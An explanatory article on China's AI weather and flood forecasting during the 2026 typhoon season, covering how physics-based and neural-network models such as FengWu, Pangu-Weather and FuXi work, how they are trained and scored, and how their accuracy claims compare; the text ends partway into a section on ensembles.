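# China's use of AI models for weather and flood forecasting

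## The 2026 typhoon season and how weather forecasts are made

Forecasters in China predict the weather with two kinds of computer model. The older kind, numerical weather prediction, solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, usually on a supercomputer. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, and it produces a forecast in a fraction of the time. Both kinds were running in August 2026 as Typhoon Dolphin approached the Chinese coast, according to the Reuters report *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (Hall and Yang, 2026). The same week, *Climate Gambit* (Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, described a flood "super brain", a program from Xi'an University of Technology that uses weather, hydraulic and terrain data to compute where water will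 go.

Three Chinese systems, FengWu (Shanghai AI Laboratory), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University), are among the few AI models that researchers credit with matching or beating conventional forecasts on some measures of accuracy. Their best-known foreign counterparts include Google's GraphCast and the AI system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Hall and Yang expect forecasters to keep using AI models alongside conventional physics-based models for some time.

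### The storms of July and August

By 1 September 2026, 24 typhoons had formed over the north-western Pacific and the South China Sea, 10.4 more than normal for the date, and seven had made landfall in China, 2.1 more than normal. These counts come from the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the national weather service, as reported in *台风、高温干旱、极端强降水，9月极端天气需注意* (刘, 2026).

Maysak was the first to land, reaching the island of Hainan on 3 July. It entered Guangxi, the region bordering Vietnam, early on 5 July and then barely moved. It stayed over Guangxi at tropical-storm strength or above for 26 hours, compared with an average of 15.6 hours for typhoons there, according to the regional weather bureau's figures in 京报网's *广西罕见强降雨有三大特点，8日至9日全区强降雨趋于结束* (2026). At Bafeng, a village near the city of Nanning, 745.7 mm of rain fell in 24 hours. A forecaster at the regional observatory said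 in 羊城晚报's *破纪录！广西暴雨为何如此猛烈？* (2026) that this was 47.9% of a normal year's rain there. Xinhua's *新华视点｜广西防汛救灾一线见闻* (2026) reported that rainfall broke county records at 61 stations across Guangxi between 3 and 5 July.

*Typhoon-triggered flooding leaves 159 dead, 10 missing in Guangxi* (张, 2026) reported on 21 August that the floods had killed 159 people and left 10 missing. Breaches of two reservoirs, Liulan and Yunbiao, accounted for 107 of the deaths. Of the six endangered reservoirs for which the weather bureau published rainfall totals, these two received the least rain over the whole episode, 490.0 mm and 451.2 mm, compared with 686.3 mm at Baihe. So a good rain forecast alone would not have identified the deadliest places. The danger also depends on the size of the catchment, the condition of the dam and how its operators run it.

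Typhoon Bavi formed on 2 July, before Maysak landed. On 10 July forecasters expected it to come ashore the following night near the border of Zhejiang and Fujian (ABC News, *China braces for a powerful typhoon after a week of deadly storms*, 2026). Its wind and rain reached as far as the north-east. According to the CMA, Bavi was the strongest typhoon to land in Zhejiang in any July since 1949, and daily rainfall in July broke the all-time record at 15 northern stations (卢, *中国气象局：7月全国降水量略偏多 高温持续时间长*, 2026). Noul followed later in the month and landed two days after it formed, which left very little time for warnings.

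Dolphin gave plenty. It formed near the date line on 27 July, travelled more than 7,000 km and landed at Yuhuan in Zhejiang at about 5:30 p.m. on 9 August, with sustained winds of 42 metres per second (151 km/h), as Xinhua's *Typhoon Dolphin lands in Zhejiang on China's eastern coast* (2026) recorded. More than a million people left their homes. The city of Wenzhou alone moved over 900,000, according to The Straits Times' *Typhoon Dolphin hits China’s east coast, over 1 million evacuated* (2026). Later figures in Xinhua's *Hundreds of thousands evacuated as Typhoon Dolphin brings heavy rain* (2026) put the number at about 215,600 in Shanghai and 167,900 in Fujian. (The Straits Times called Dolphin the most powerful storm to hit China that year. The CMA gives that title to Noul.)

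Heavy rain continued after Dolphin's winds had weakened. From 8 to 12 August, daily rainfall broke all-time records at 14 national weather stations, from Zhejiang to as far inland as Hubei and Hebei, and August records at 47. The CMA figures in Xinhua's *受“白海豚”影响 14个国家级观测站日雨量破历史极值* (2026) include a peak of 975.9 mm over the five days in Taizhou, the city that includes Yuhuan. Dolphin brought Zhejiang more rain than any other typhoon since 1949. Later in August, a third typhoon, Saudel, came ashore on the same stretch of Yuhuan's coast as Bavi and Dolphin. The CMA's end-of-summer review, carried by 华龙网 in *降水多、台风多、高温极端 中国气象局分析今夏气候特点* (2026), described this as a first.

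Some of the season's highest readings:

| Place | Period | Rainfall | Record | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bafeng, Guangxi | 5–6 July | 745.7 mm in 24 hours | Highest in Nanning, second highest in Guangxi | 京报网 |
| Gangbei, Guangxi | Early July | 537.8 mm in 24 hours | Highest in the city of Guigang | 京报网 |
| Shitang, Guangxi | 6 July | 106.2 mm in one hour | Local hourly record | 羊城晚报 |
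| Fangcheng, Guangxi | June–August | 438.6 mm in a day | Station record | 华龙网 |
| Huangshan, Anhui | June–August | 336.1 mm in a day | Station record | 华龙网 |
| Qianxi, Hebei | July | 315.3 mm in a day | Station record | 卢 |
| Shenyang, Liaoning | July | 248.6 mm in a day | Station record | 卢 |

These reports give the new records but not the old ones, so they do not show how large the margins were. China's mean rainfall for June to August was 338.4 mm, only 2.0% above normal, yet daily totals broke all-time records at 44 national stations. The national average does not show where the rain fell or how fast. Those two things made the year extraordinary, and they are the hardest to forecast.

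*今年汛期为何极端天气总是“无缝衔接”？* (高, 2026) reports that CMA specialists attributed the season's extreme weather to a combination of causes. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, was developing quickly. It strengthened the subtropical high, the large high-pressure area over the western Pacific whose edge steers most typhoons that approach China. Moist air flowed into southern China, and more of it reached the north as the high expanded northwards. Long-term warming also increased the moisture, since air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming.

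### From observations to a forecast

A conventional forecast begins with measurements. Ground stations, balloons, ships, buoys and aircraft measure pressure, temperature, wind and humidity. Radars detect rain, and satellites measure radiation, from which computers infer temperature and moisture at various heights. A typhoon like Dolphin spends most of its life over open ocean, where satellites supply nearly all the data.

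The equations, however, need a value for every quantity at every grid point. Data assimilation supplies those values by combining new observations with a recent forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. The principle is easiest to see with one temperature at one place. Suppose a forecast made six hours ago gives 20 °C for the present moment, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 23 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is

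estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

Here σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. K is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4 °C. The estimate is closer to the thermometer reading than to the forecast because the thermometer is more reliable. Its typical error, about 0.9 °C, is smaller than that of either the forecast or the observation. Weather services solve this problem for many millions of values at once. One balloon reading then corrects the estimate for some distance around it, because forecast errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar.

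Meteorologists also run the procedure over past decades to produce a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. They therefore depend on physics-based forecasting for their training data, and usually for their starting state as well.

Next comes the forecast proper. The equations are those of ordinary physics: Newton's laws of motion on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass, energy and water, and the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and density. Nobody can solve them exactly for the whole atmosphere, so the computer divides the air into boxes and advances each box by a short time step. Wind carrying warm or cool air from one box to the next makes a simple example:

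new temperature = old temperature − (u × Δt / Δx) × (old temperature − upwind temperature)

where u is the wind speed, Δt the time step and Δx the grid spacing. With a wind of 10 metres per second, a step of 300 seconds and a spacing of 10 km, the fraction u × Δt / Δx is 0.3. If the box is at 25 °C and its upwind neighbour at 20 °C, the box cools to 25 − 0.3 × 5 = 23.5 °C. The computer makes this kind of update for every variable in every box, then starts again from the result, until it has stepped forward ten days or more.

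That fraction is also why more detailed forecasts need so much more computing. If it rises above 1, air crosses more than one box in a step, and in a simple scheme like this one the calculated values soon grow without limit. Finer grids therefore need shorter steps. Halving the horizontal spacing replaces each box with four, and each of those needs twice as many steps, so the computing grows about eightfold. Doubling the number of vertical layers too makes it sixteenfold. Going from 10 km to 1 km multiplies the work by roughly a thousand. More sophisticated schemes tolerate longer steps, which reduces this growth somewhat, but the growth is the main reason that weather services buy supercomputers.

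It is also why the grid stays coarse compared with the weather that does much of the damage. A thundercloud may be only a few kilometres across and fit inside a single box of a global model, so the model has to estimate the cloud's overall effect from the average conditions in the box, using approximate formulas that meteorologists call parameterisations. Much of the error in forecasts of heavy rain comes from these formulas, and better starting data does not remove it.

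A human forecaster makes the final decision about what to warn about, after comparing several models and allowing for their known biases and for local terrain. Dolphin shows why this takes more than reading a map. On the morning of 10 August, the National Meteorological Center, the CMA's forecasting arm, kept only a blue typhoon alert, the lowest of four levels, in force because the storm was weakening. That same day, a district of Shanghai issued the highest rainstorm alert. Both alerts were reasonable because the rain had not eased as the wind weakened.

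### Why small errors grow

The starting state of a forecast is always slightly wrong, and the errors grow because wind moves the pressure and temperature patterns that drive it. If the wind in the model is a little off, the model moves air to the wrong place, which changes the pressure there and, in turn, the wind. Duan Wansuo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that tiny changes in the initial conditions can significantly shift a typhoon's path (Du, 2026, *Chinese researchers develop AI-driven system to improve typhoon track forecasts*).

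The Guangxi weather bureau located Maysak in a saddle between the subtropical high and another high over the continent, where the steering winds were weak. Two forecasts that start a typhoon a few kilometres apart in such a spot can show it leaving in different directions.

As long as errors are small, they grow roughly exponentially:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. Suppose d is two days, a plausible figure for the large-scale flow. An error then grows 32-fold in ten days. Now suppose that better satellites cut the starting error in half, which would be an enormous achievement. The gain is one doubling time: the twelve-day forecast becomes as good as the ten-day forecast used to be. Errors in individual thunderstorms double much faster, within hours, and some of that error spreads upwards into the larger pattern. Growth levels off only when the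 forecast resembles the real weather no more closely than a random day from the same season would.

For this reason, a statement about accuracy means little without the lead time, the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. The forecast of Dolphin's landfall that FengWu's commercial partner advertises had a lead time of five days. Nobody could have tracked Noul itself for more than two days before it landed.

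### Scoring a forecast

Two scores recur in almost every comparison of weather models. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a miss, in the units of the quantity itself:

RMSE = √[ Σ(f − o)² / N ]

where f is the forecast value, o the observed value and N the number of points. Anomaly correlation (ACC) measures how well forecast departures from normal match observed ones. With c for the normal value at that place and time of year,

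ACC = Σ(f − c)(o − c) / √[ Σ(f − c)² × Σ(o − c)² ]

A score of 1 means that the two patterns of departures match perfectly, and 0 means no relation between them. On a global grid, meteorologists also give less weight to points near the poles, where the boxes are smaller. Three invented cities are enough to show the arithmetic, in degrees Celsius:

| City | Normal | Observed | Forecast | Observed departure | Forecast departure | Error |
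|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 31 | 30 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 30 | 29 | 30 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 26 | 28 | 29 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

The RMSE is √[(1 + 1 + 1) / 3] = 1 °C. The ACC's numerator is (2 × 3) + (0 × −1) + (3 × 2) = 12 and its denominator is √(13 × 14), or about 13.5, so the ACC is about 0.89.

Meteorologists customarily treat an ACC of 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast. They usually apply this threshold to forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up. A map of this height shows the broad pattern of highs and lows. FengWu's developers mean this kind of threshold when they claim skilful forecasts beyond ten days, a claim that Hall and Yang repeat.

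Each score misses something. The ACC measures how well the forecast matches the pattern of the departures, but not their strength. If the forecast had doubled every observed departure, to +6, −2 and +4, the ACC would be a perfect 1, while the RMSE would rise to about 2.2 °C.

The weakness of RMSE matters more for typhoons and rain. If 100 mm of rain falls on one district and none on its neighbour, a forecast that predicts the storm at full strength but over the wrong district has an RMSE of 100 mm. Predicting no rain scores better, at about 71 mm, and predicting 50 mm in both districts scores best, at 50 mm. An emergency manager would surely prefer the misplaced storm to the forecast of a dry day. A model tuned to minimise squared error will tend to smooth out the kind of extremes that broke records in Guangxi and Zhejiang, and the loss will hardly affect a global average, because a typhoon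 covers so few of the boxes.

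## How the global AI models produce a forecast

An AI weather model replaces one part of the forecasting process, the physical equations that calculate the atmosphere's next state from its current one. It instead uses a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which a computer has tuned on decades of weather records until the formula's output resembled the weather that followed.

### One state in, the next state out

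*Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which illustrates the basic procedure. The model uses a global grid of 1,440 by 721 points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Each point has values for five quantities at 13 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, eastward and northward wind speeds, and geopotential, a measure of the pressure level's height. It also has values for four surface quantities: sea-level pressure, temperature 2 metres above the ground, and eastward and northward wind speeds at 10 metres. That makes 5 × 13 + 4 = 69 numbers per point, or about 72 million for the globe.

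Pangu-Weather does not predict rainfall, so it cannot on its own forecast how much water will fall on a river basin. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) excludes the model from its rainfall comparison for this reason. The first version of FengWu also omits rainfall, while FuXi predicts the six-hour total.

The network, f, turns the state X at time t into a predicted state X̂ one step later:

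X̂(t + Δt) = f(X(t); θ)

Here θ stands for the tuned numbers, or parameters, of which each Pangu-Weather network has about 64 million. The computer then feeds the output back in as the next input:

X̂(t + 2Δt) = f(X̂(t + Δt); θ)

A ten-day forecast with six-hour steps takes 40 rounds. The first round starts from an estimate of the real atmosphere, and each later round starts from the previous round's forecast. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on a newer AI weather model, describes this as the field's standard procedure, with steps of 6 to 24 hours.

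FuXi and Google's GraphCast take the current state and the one from six hours earlier as input, so they can use the recent change in the weather as well as its current pattern. Pangu-Weather and FengWu use only one state. Huawei's team said it did this for Pangu-Weather because its GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, had too little memory for more.

### Inside the network

Pangu-Weather first rescales every field by subtracting its long-term mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that quantities with large values, such as pressure, don't outweigh those with small ones, such as humidity. It then groups neighbouring points into patches measuring four by four points and two pressure levels deep, and turns each patch into a list of 192 numbers. The result is a block of eight layers, seven for the upper air and one for the surface, each containing 360 by 181 patches.

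Next the patches exchange information. Pangu-Weather is a transformer, a kind of network that computer scientists first developed for language, and its central operation is attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √D + B) V

The model computes three lists of numbers for each patch, a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). The more closely one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more of the other patch's value it takes in. The softmax function converts the matches into shares that add up to 1, D is the length of the lists, and B adjusts for the two patches' positions. A patch just ahead of a cold front can therefore take in information about the cold air behind it.

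The block contains 521,280 patches. Comparing every patch with every other would involve about 272 billion pairs per layer. Pangu-Weather compares patches only within windows of at most 144 patches, which cuts the number of pairs to about 75 million. The windows shift by half their size from one layer to the next, so information can still pass between them.

Earlier AI models mostly worked with flat maps. Pangu-Weather treats height as a third dimension, so that air at one level interacts with the air just above and below it, as it does in a rising cloud. It also makes the correction B depend on latitude and height. Neighbouring columns of the grid are 28 km apart at the equator but 14 km at 60° north, so a correction that suits one latitude would be wrong at the other. This multiplies the number of correction parameters by 527 without increasing the amount of computation.

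The Shanghai AI Laboratory built *FengWu* with partners including the city's weather bureau. The model sorts its input by type into six groups (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023): surface values, geopotential, humidity, temperature and the two components of the wind. Each group has its own encoder, a small network that condenses the data. A shared transformer then combines the six outputs, and six separate decoders turn the result back into weather maps. The developers reasoned that wind and humidity behave as differently as pictures and text do, and that a network should learn the patterns of each before relating them. The original FengWu covered 37 pressure levels, or 189 numbers per point. The version later released for general use has 13 levels and 69 numbers per point, like Pangu-Weather.

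FuXi's network is the most conventional of the three. It condenses both input states together, halves the resolution again to save memory, passes the result through 48 transformer blocks and then restores the full grid (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, *FuXi*).

### What training minimises

To train the network, the computer picks a moment from the archive, uses the network to predict the next state, compares the prediction with the ERA5 data for that time, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. Pangu-Weather's networks were trained on 341,880 hourly states from 1979 to 2017, using each state a hundred times.

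The formula for the difference is the training loss, and it determines what kind of forecast the network learns to make. FuXi's loss is an average of absolute errors:

L = Σ a × |X̂ − X| / (C × H × W)

The sum runs over C variables and a grid of H by W points. The weight a shrinks towards the poles, as it does in the accuracy scores. Pangu-Weather also uses absolute errors, with a fixed weight for each variable, such as 3.00 for geopotential and 0.54 for the northward wind. Huawei's team set these weights after an early trial run, so that no variable would dominate. GraphCast uses squared errors, and its developers also chose the weights.

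FengWu learns its weights. For every value, the network outputs a best estimate μ and also an expected error σ, and training makes the true value x as probable as possible under a bell curve with that centre and width. Leaving out a constant, this means minimising

L = ln σ + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose a temperature forecast misses by 2 °C. With σ = 1, the loss is 0 + 4/2 = 2. With σ = 2, it falls to 0.69 + 0.5 = 1.19, and with σ = 4 it rises to 1.386 + 0.125, or about 1.51. The loss is lowest when σ equals the actual size of the error, so the network learns to estimate the typical size of its errors. Dividing by σ² then gives easy and hard quantities equal weight, so a miss of 2 where misses of 2 are normal counts as much as a miss of 10 where misses of 10 are normal.

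This spares the developers a long search for good weights, but it may make forecasts around typhoons less accurate. The weather there is hard to predict, so σ is probably large, and a large σ reduces the penalty for errors during training.

### Errors that build up from step to step

A network that predicts one step accurately can still produce a poor forecast after forty steps. It was trained on states from the ERA5 archive, but from the second step onwards its input is its own slightly wrong output, which may not resemble any state in the archive. The network has no built-in physical laws to bring the forecast back to a realistic state. Much of the difference between the Chinese models is in how they handle this problem.

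Huawei's answer was to take fewer steps. It trained four separate networks, which jump ahead by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and the program always uses the longest jump that still fits. A 56-hour forecast takes two jumps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1:

24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 56

A 56-hour forecast takes five rounds this way, instead of the 56 that the one-hour network would need alone. A seven-day forecast takes 7 rounds with the 24-hour network and 168 with the one-hour network. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared the four networks on weather from March 2018. The one-hour network's accuracy dropped dramatically over the week, while the 24-hour network's dropped far less.

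With this method, a 72-hour forecast takes three rounds, but a 71-hour forecast takes eight (24 + 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1) and is clearly worse for some variables, such as temperature near the ground. Neighbouring hours also come from different chains of networks, so their forecasts may not fit together smoothly, which matters to anyone following a storm hour by hour. Jumps longer than 24 hours would reduce the number of rounds further, but Huawei's team found them much harder for the networks to learn.

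At Google, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) kept the six-hour step in *GraphCast* but changed the training. They ran the network for several rounds in a row and penalised the error over all of them, starting with one round and working up to 12, or three days. This teaches the network to cope with its own output. But the computer has to keep the calculations for all 12 rounds in memory at once, which limits how many rounds the training can include.

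FengWu's replay buffer, a store of the network's earlier predictions, achieves something similar with less memory. In each round of training, the network takes an input from either ERA5 or the buffer and predicts six hours ahead. The prediction then goes into the buffer, replacing the oldest entry. A prediction for Tuesday noon may later be used as the input for predicting Tuesday evening, and that result as the input for predicting midnight. Over time the network trains on states that are many prediction steps old, including the errors they contain, but the computer only has to process one step at a time. When the developers removed the buffer, errors at longer lead times grew markedly.

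Google's researchers had found that training a network over more rounds improves its forecast for next week but worsens its forecast for tomorrow, so no single network is best at both. The Fudan team's model, FuXi, therefore uses three networks in sequence. FuXi-Short covers days 0 to 5, and its twentieth output becomes the input of FuXi-Medium, which covers days 5 to 10. FuXi-Long then covers days 10 to 15. FuXi-Medium and FuXi-Long each begin training with the parameters of the network before. Running FuXi-Short for every training example of FuXi-Medium would have been too slow, so the team stored FuXi-Short's output for 2012 to 2017 and trained FuXi-Medium on that.

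In the team's test on 2018 data, FuXi and GraphCast performed about equally well for the first seven days of the forecast, and FuXi did better after that. This fits the idea behind the cascade, although the two models also differ in their networks and loss functions.

### Why the forecasts blur

A smoothed forecast can have a lower root-mean-square error than a sharp but slightly misplaced one. Training a network with squared error in its loss therefore pushes it toward smoother forecasts.

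Suppose that 100 mm of rain will fall in one of two places, with equal chance, and that nothing in the present state of the atmosphere shows which. A network that forecasts 50 mm in both places has a squared error of 50² + 50² = 5,000 whatever happens. If it picks one place, it is right half the time, with an error of 0, and wrong half the time, with an error of 100² + 100² = 20,000. The expected error is 10,000, twice as much. Training therefore pushes the network towards 50 mm in both places, which is the one outcome that cannot occur. In general, for a forecast f and an uncertain outcome o with mean m,

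expected (f − o)² = (f − m)² + variance of o

No forecast can change the variance, so the best choice is always f = m, the average of everything that might happen.

Training on absolute error, as Pangu-Weather and FuXi do, does not solve this problem, because it rewards forecasting the median instead of the mean. If the storm is equally likely to hit either of two places, every option has an expected error of 100. With three equally likely places, a forecast of no rain anywhere has an error of 100, while a forecast that picks one place has an expected error of 133. Each place will most likely stay dry, so the network minimizes its expected error by leaving the storm out.

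The blurring is slight six hours ahead, when a storm's position is fairly certain, and grows with lead time. Training over many rounds increases it. Google's team found that adding rounds to the loss made GraphCast's forecasts more accurate at long lead times but also blurrier. Pangu-Weather's three-day maps have smoother contours than those of ECMWF's physics-based model, which keeps small structures, though not always in the right place. Blurring is one reason these models underestimate typhoon winds, and it also affects their forecasts of record-breaking weather.

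Blurring explains very few of the cases in which GraphCast beats ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Lam and colleagues compared the two on 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them, and still did on 88.0% after they applied the best possible blurring filter to both forecasts. GraphCast places large weather patterns more accurately, but its forecasts also lose detail that a flood forecaster needs.

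### Where the starting state comes from

The original tests took the starting state from ERA5, which live forecasts cannot use because it is released about five days late. The delay also makes ERA5 better, because it allows time to include observations that arrive late.

ERA5 also uses observations made after the time each state describes. Its midnight and noon states use observations from three hours before to nine hours after, while the starting states of ECMWF's live forecasts use only those within three hours either way. An AI model that starts from ERA5 at midnight therefore benefits from measurements made up to nine in the morning. Google's team avoided this advantage by starting its test forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, when both sources include observations up to three hours ahead. FengWu's and FuXi's developers started theirs at 00:00 and 12:00. The FengWu paper acknowledges that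 ERA5's better starting states favour AI models over ECMWF's physics-based forecast, and Huawei's team calls its own comparison of typhoon tracks "somewhat unfair" for the same reason.

In live use, the models usually start from an operational analysis, the atmospheric state that a weather service estimates by data assimilation for its own physics-based forecast. ECMWF's analysis differs slightly from ERA5 in its errors and fine detail, so a network trained only on ERA5 receives input slightly unlike its training data. According to *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), FengWu's developers further trained the version in daily use on ECMWF analyses from 2017 to 2021. The public version has not had this training, so researchers who download and test it are testing a different model from the one used to follow Typhoon Dolphin.

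FuXi's developers named the reliance on conventional analyses as a limitation in 2023 and set out to remove it. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a "data-to-forecast" system that uses machine learning at every step from observations to global forecast. It replaces data assimilation as well as the forecast model, the only part that Pangu-Weather and its rivals replaced. Two of the researchers work at the CMA's centre for Earth system modelling, so the national weather service is directly involved.

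Producing the analysis from raw observations is probably harder for a neural network than forecasting from it. A satellite measures radiation along a moving strip of the globe, not temperature on a grid. The network has to learn how much weight to give each measurement and how large an area it should affect, which a conventional system computes from known error sizes. If developers use a reanalysis as the correct answer during training, the system no longer needs a physics-based model from day to day, but it still inherits the errors of the model behind the reanalysis. The practical benefit for China is that its forecasters would no longer need ECMWF's analysis to get the best results from a Chinese AI model.

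### The claim that FengWu beat GraphCast

Hall and Yang reported in August 2026 that FengWu had outperformed GraphCast on roughly 80% of the weather variables evaluated, a figure they attributed to FengWu's developers. The developers ran the test themselves for their April 2023 FengWu paper, using forecasts for 2018, a year excluded from the training data. They used ERA5 data both to start the forecasts and to check them.

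The 80% refers to 880 targets, each a combination of a variable and a lead time. Ten days contain 40 six-hour steps, so the targets cover 22 of the 189 variables that FengWu predicts. The targets are far from independent, because a model that forecasts the wind better at nine days will almost certainly also do so at nine days and six hours, and the two results are counted separately.

A percentage of this kind also depends heavily on which targets are counted. In its developers' own comparison with ECMWF, GraphCast was significantly better on 89.9% of targets, and on 99.7% when they left out the two highest levels, in the stratosphere, where it was weak. Both figures are correct, but few people on the ground care about the stratosphere for its own sake.

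FengWu and GraphCast were about equally accurate at lead times of one to five days, except for temperature near the ground. FengWu was more accurate at longer lead times. At ten days, its typical error in geopotential at 500 hectopascals was 651 m²/s², 11% lower than GraphCast's 733. This is equivalent to an error of about 66 metres instead of 75 in the height of that pressure level. The improvement is less relevant to evacuations, which authorities decide on within the first five days. Both models started from ERA5, so its advantages do not distort the comparison.

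FengWu's other well-known claim, skilful forecasts beyond ten days, is based on the same test. Its anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal pattern stayed above 0.6 for 10.75 days. FuXi's developers reported 10.5 days for their model and 9.25 for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. For temperature near the ground, the figures are 11.5 days for FengWu and 14.5 for FuXi, a suspiciously large gap given how close the two models are on the other measure. Different definitions of "normal" may explain part of the gap. The FengWu paper warns that the score can change significantly depending on whether the normal value is calculated by the day or by the hour.

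Comparisons with ECMWF are also harder to interpret because AI models and ECMWF's forecasts are usually scored against different reference data. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, which tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on weather from 2020, follows the common practice of scoring AI models against ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis. Scoring everything against ERA5 would penalise the physics-based forecasts for small systematic differences between ERA5 and that analysis. The practice is sensible, but it means small margins between AI models and ECMWF deserve little weight.

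### From the 2023 results to the current models

The order in which the early models appeared explains some claims that still circulate. Huawei released Pangu-Weather in November 2022 and reported lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based forecast on every variable tested. Its five-day error for the 500-hectopascal geopotential was 296.7 m²/s², compared with 333.7 for ECMWF's forecast. GraphCast followed in December and beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Huawei's team had published. FengWu overtook GraphCast at long range in April 2023, and FuXi did so in June. Each time, the newer model's developers announced the result themselves, and the lead lasted a few months.

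*Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes FengWu-GHR, a later version of FengWu with a grid spacing of 9 km that produces skilful forecasts up to 11 days ahead. *The operational medium-range deterministic weather forecasting can be extended* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that FengWu performs better than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, and adds an ensemble. There is less independent evidence from daily use. *A study of the extended-range weather forecasts by artificial intelligence models* (He and Chan, 2025) followed Pangu-Weather and FengWu in real time, with particular attention to severe weather in eastern and southern China, and found that in some respects they may extend the useful forecast range a couple of days beyond ten.

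The ECMWF forecasts that serve as the standard of comparison have also changed. ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025 and an ensemble version on 1 July. It reports that both are more accurate than its physics-based forecasts for most quantities, in the upper air and at the surface. Version 2 followed on 12 May 2026, along with an upgrade of the physics-based model (AlphaGalileo, *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS*, 2026). The new ensemble version also forecasts ocean waves and snow. With the upgrade, ECMWF ended its experimental runs of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two other outside models.

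Google's successor to GraphCast, GenCast, produces ensembles. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a newer Google model, WN-C, beats GenCast on 99.8% of the combinations of variable and level tested. WN-C's one-day forecast is about as good as a GenCast forecast issued 12 hours later, and its seven-day forecast is about as good as one issued 17 hours later.

A win over GraphCast is therefore weak evidence of where FengWu stands in late 2026. FengWu's 2025 results list GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but not AIFS, as the AI models it outperformed. ECMWF (2026) credits FengWu with improving on GraphCast at longer lead times, but does so in a slide on the history of the field, which is not a test of the models. A fair ranking would need the current versions of FengWu, FuXi and AIFS, all started from the same analysis on the same days and scored against the same observations.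 Until someone publishes one, the safest reading is that the Chinese models are in the leading group and that their order within it is unknown.

ECMWF (2026) runs both kinds of model and gives its aim as combining their strengths, not replacing the physics-based one.

### What it costs to train and to run

Training is the expensive part, and the bills differ enormously:

| Model | Chips | Training time | Chip-days |
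|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 192 V100 GPUs | 16 days for each of four networks | About 12,300 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 chips | About four weeks | About 900 |
| FengWu | 32 A100 GPUs | 17 days | 544 |
| FuXi | 8 A100 GPUs | 30 hours, then about two days for each of three networks | About 58 |

An A100 chip has about 2.6 times the peak speed of a V100. Even after adjusting for this, Pangu-Weather used more than eight times as much computing as FengWu, partly because Huawei's team trained four networks from scratch on hourly data, while FengWu and FuXi used data at six-hour intervals. The figures cover only the final training runs, not the failed experiments before them. Still, a university group needed only eight GPUs and a little over a week to train FuXi, which matched Google's model.

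Running the models takes very little computation. Pangu-Weather takes 1.4 seconds on one GPU for a 24-hour step, or 14 seconds for ten days. FengWu takes 0.6 seconds per six-hour step and finishes ten days in under 30 seconds. GraphCast takes less than a minute on a single chip. By comparison, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

The difference in energy use is just as large. FengWu's developers estimate that a ten-day run uses 12 kilojoules, about what a kettle uses in six seconds. They estimate that one physics-based run from ECMWF's ensemble, on a coarser grid of 18 km, uses 26.6 megajoules, about 2,000 times as much. Both estimates are based on the rated power of the chips or computers, so they leave out cooling and many other uses of energy.

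The same method gives a rough estimate of the energy used in training. At 0.4 kilowatts per chip, FengWu's 544 chip-days used about 19 gigajoules, as much as 700 of those physics-based runs. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 members, so FengWu's training used about as much energy as 14 ensemble forecasts. This estimate excludes the energy ECMWF used to produce ERA5, which every developer has been able to use for free.

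With running costs this low, a provincial weather bureau that has a starting state can produce its own global forecast on one GPU.

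## Ensembles and forecasts beyond ten days

A weather bureau that can run a ten-day forecast in under a minute can also run it fifty times, starting each run from a slightly different estimate of the current weather. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows how much the outcome depends on errors in that estimate, which a single run cannot do.

### Turning many runs into a probability

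Suppose one forecast has a typhoon passing 150 km south of a city in three days' time. The city's officials cannot tell from it whether a direct hit is almost impossible or a one-in-four chance, and the decision to evacuate depends on exactly that. Moving people out costs some amount C whatever the storm does. Leaving them in place costs a much larger amount L if the storm hits, and nothing if it misses. If the probability of a hit is p, staying costs p × L on average, so evacuation is the better choice when

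p > C / L

If a disaster would cause losses twenty times the cost of protecting against it, a 5% chance of it happening is enough to justify acting. Nobody values lives this precisely, but officials use the same reasoning when they evacuate a coast for a storm that will probably land elsewhere.

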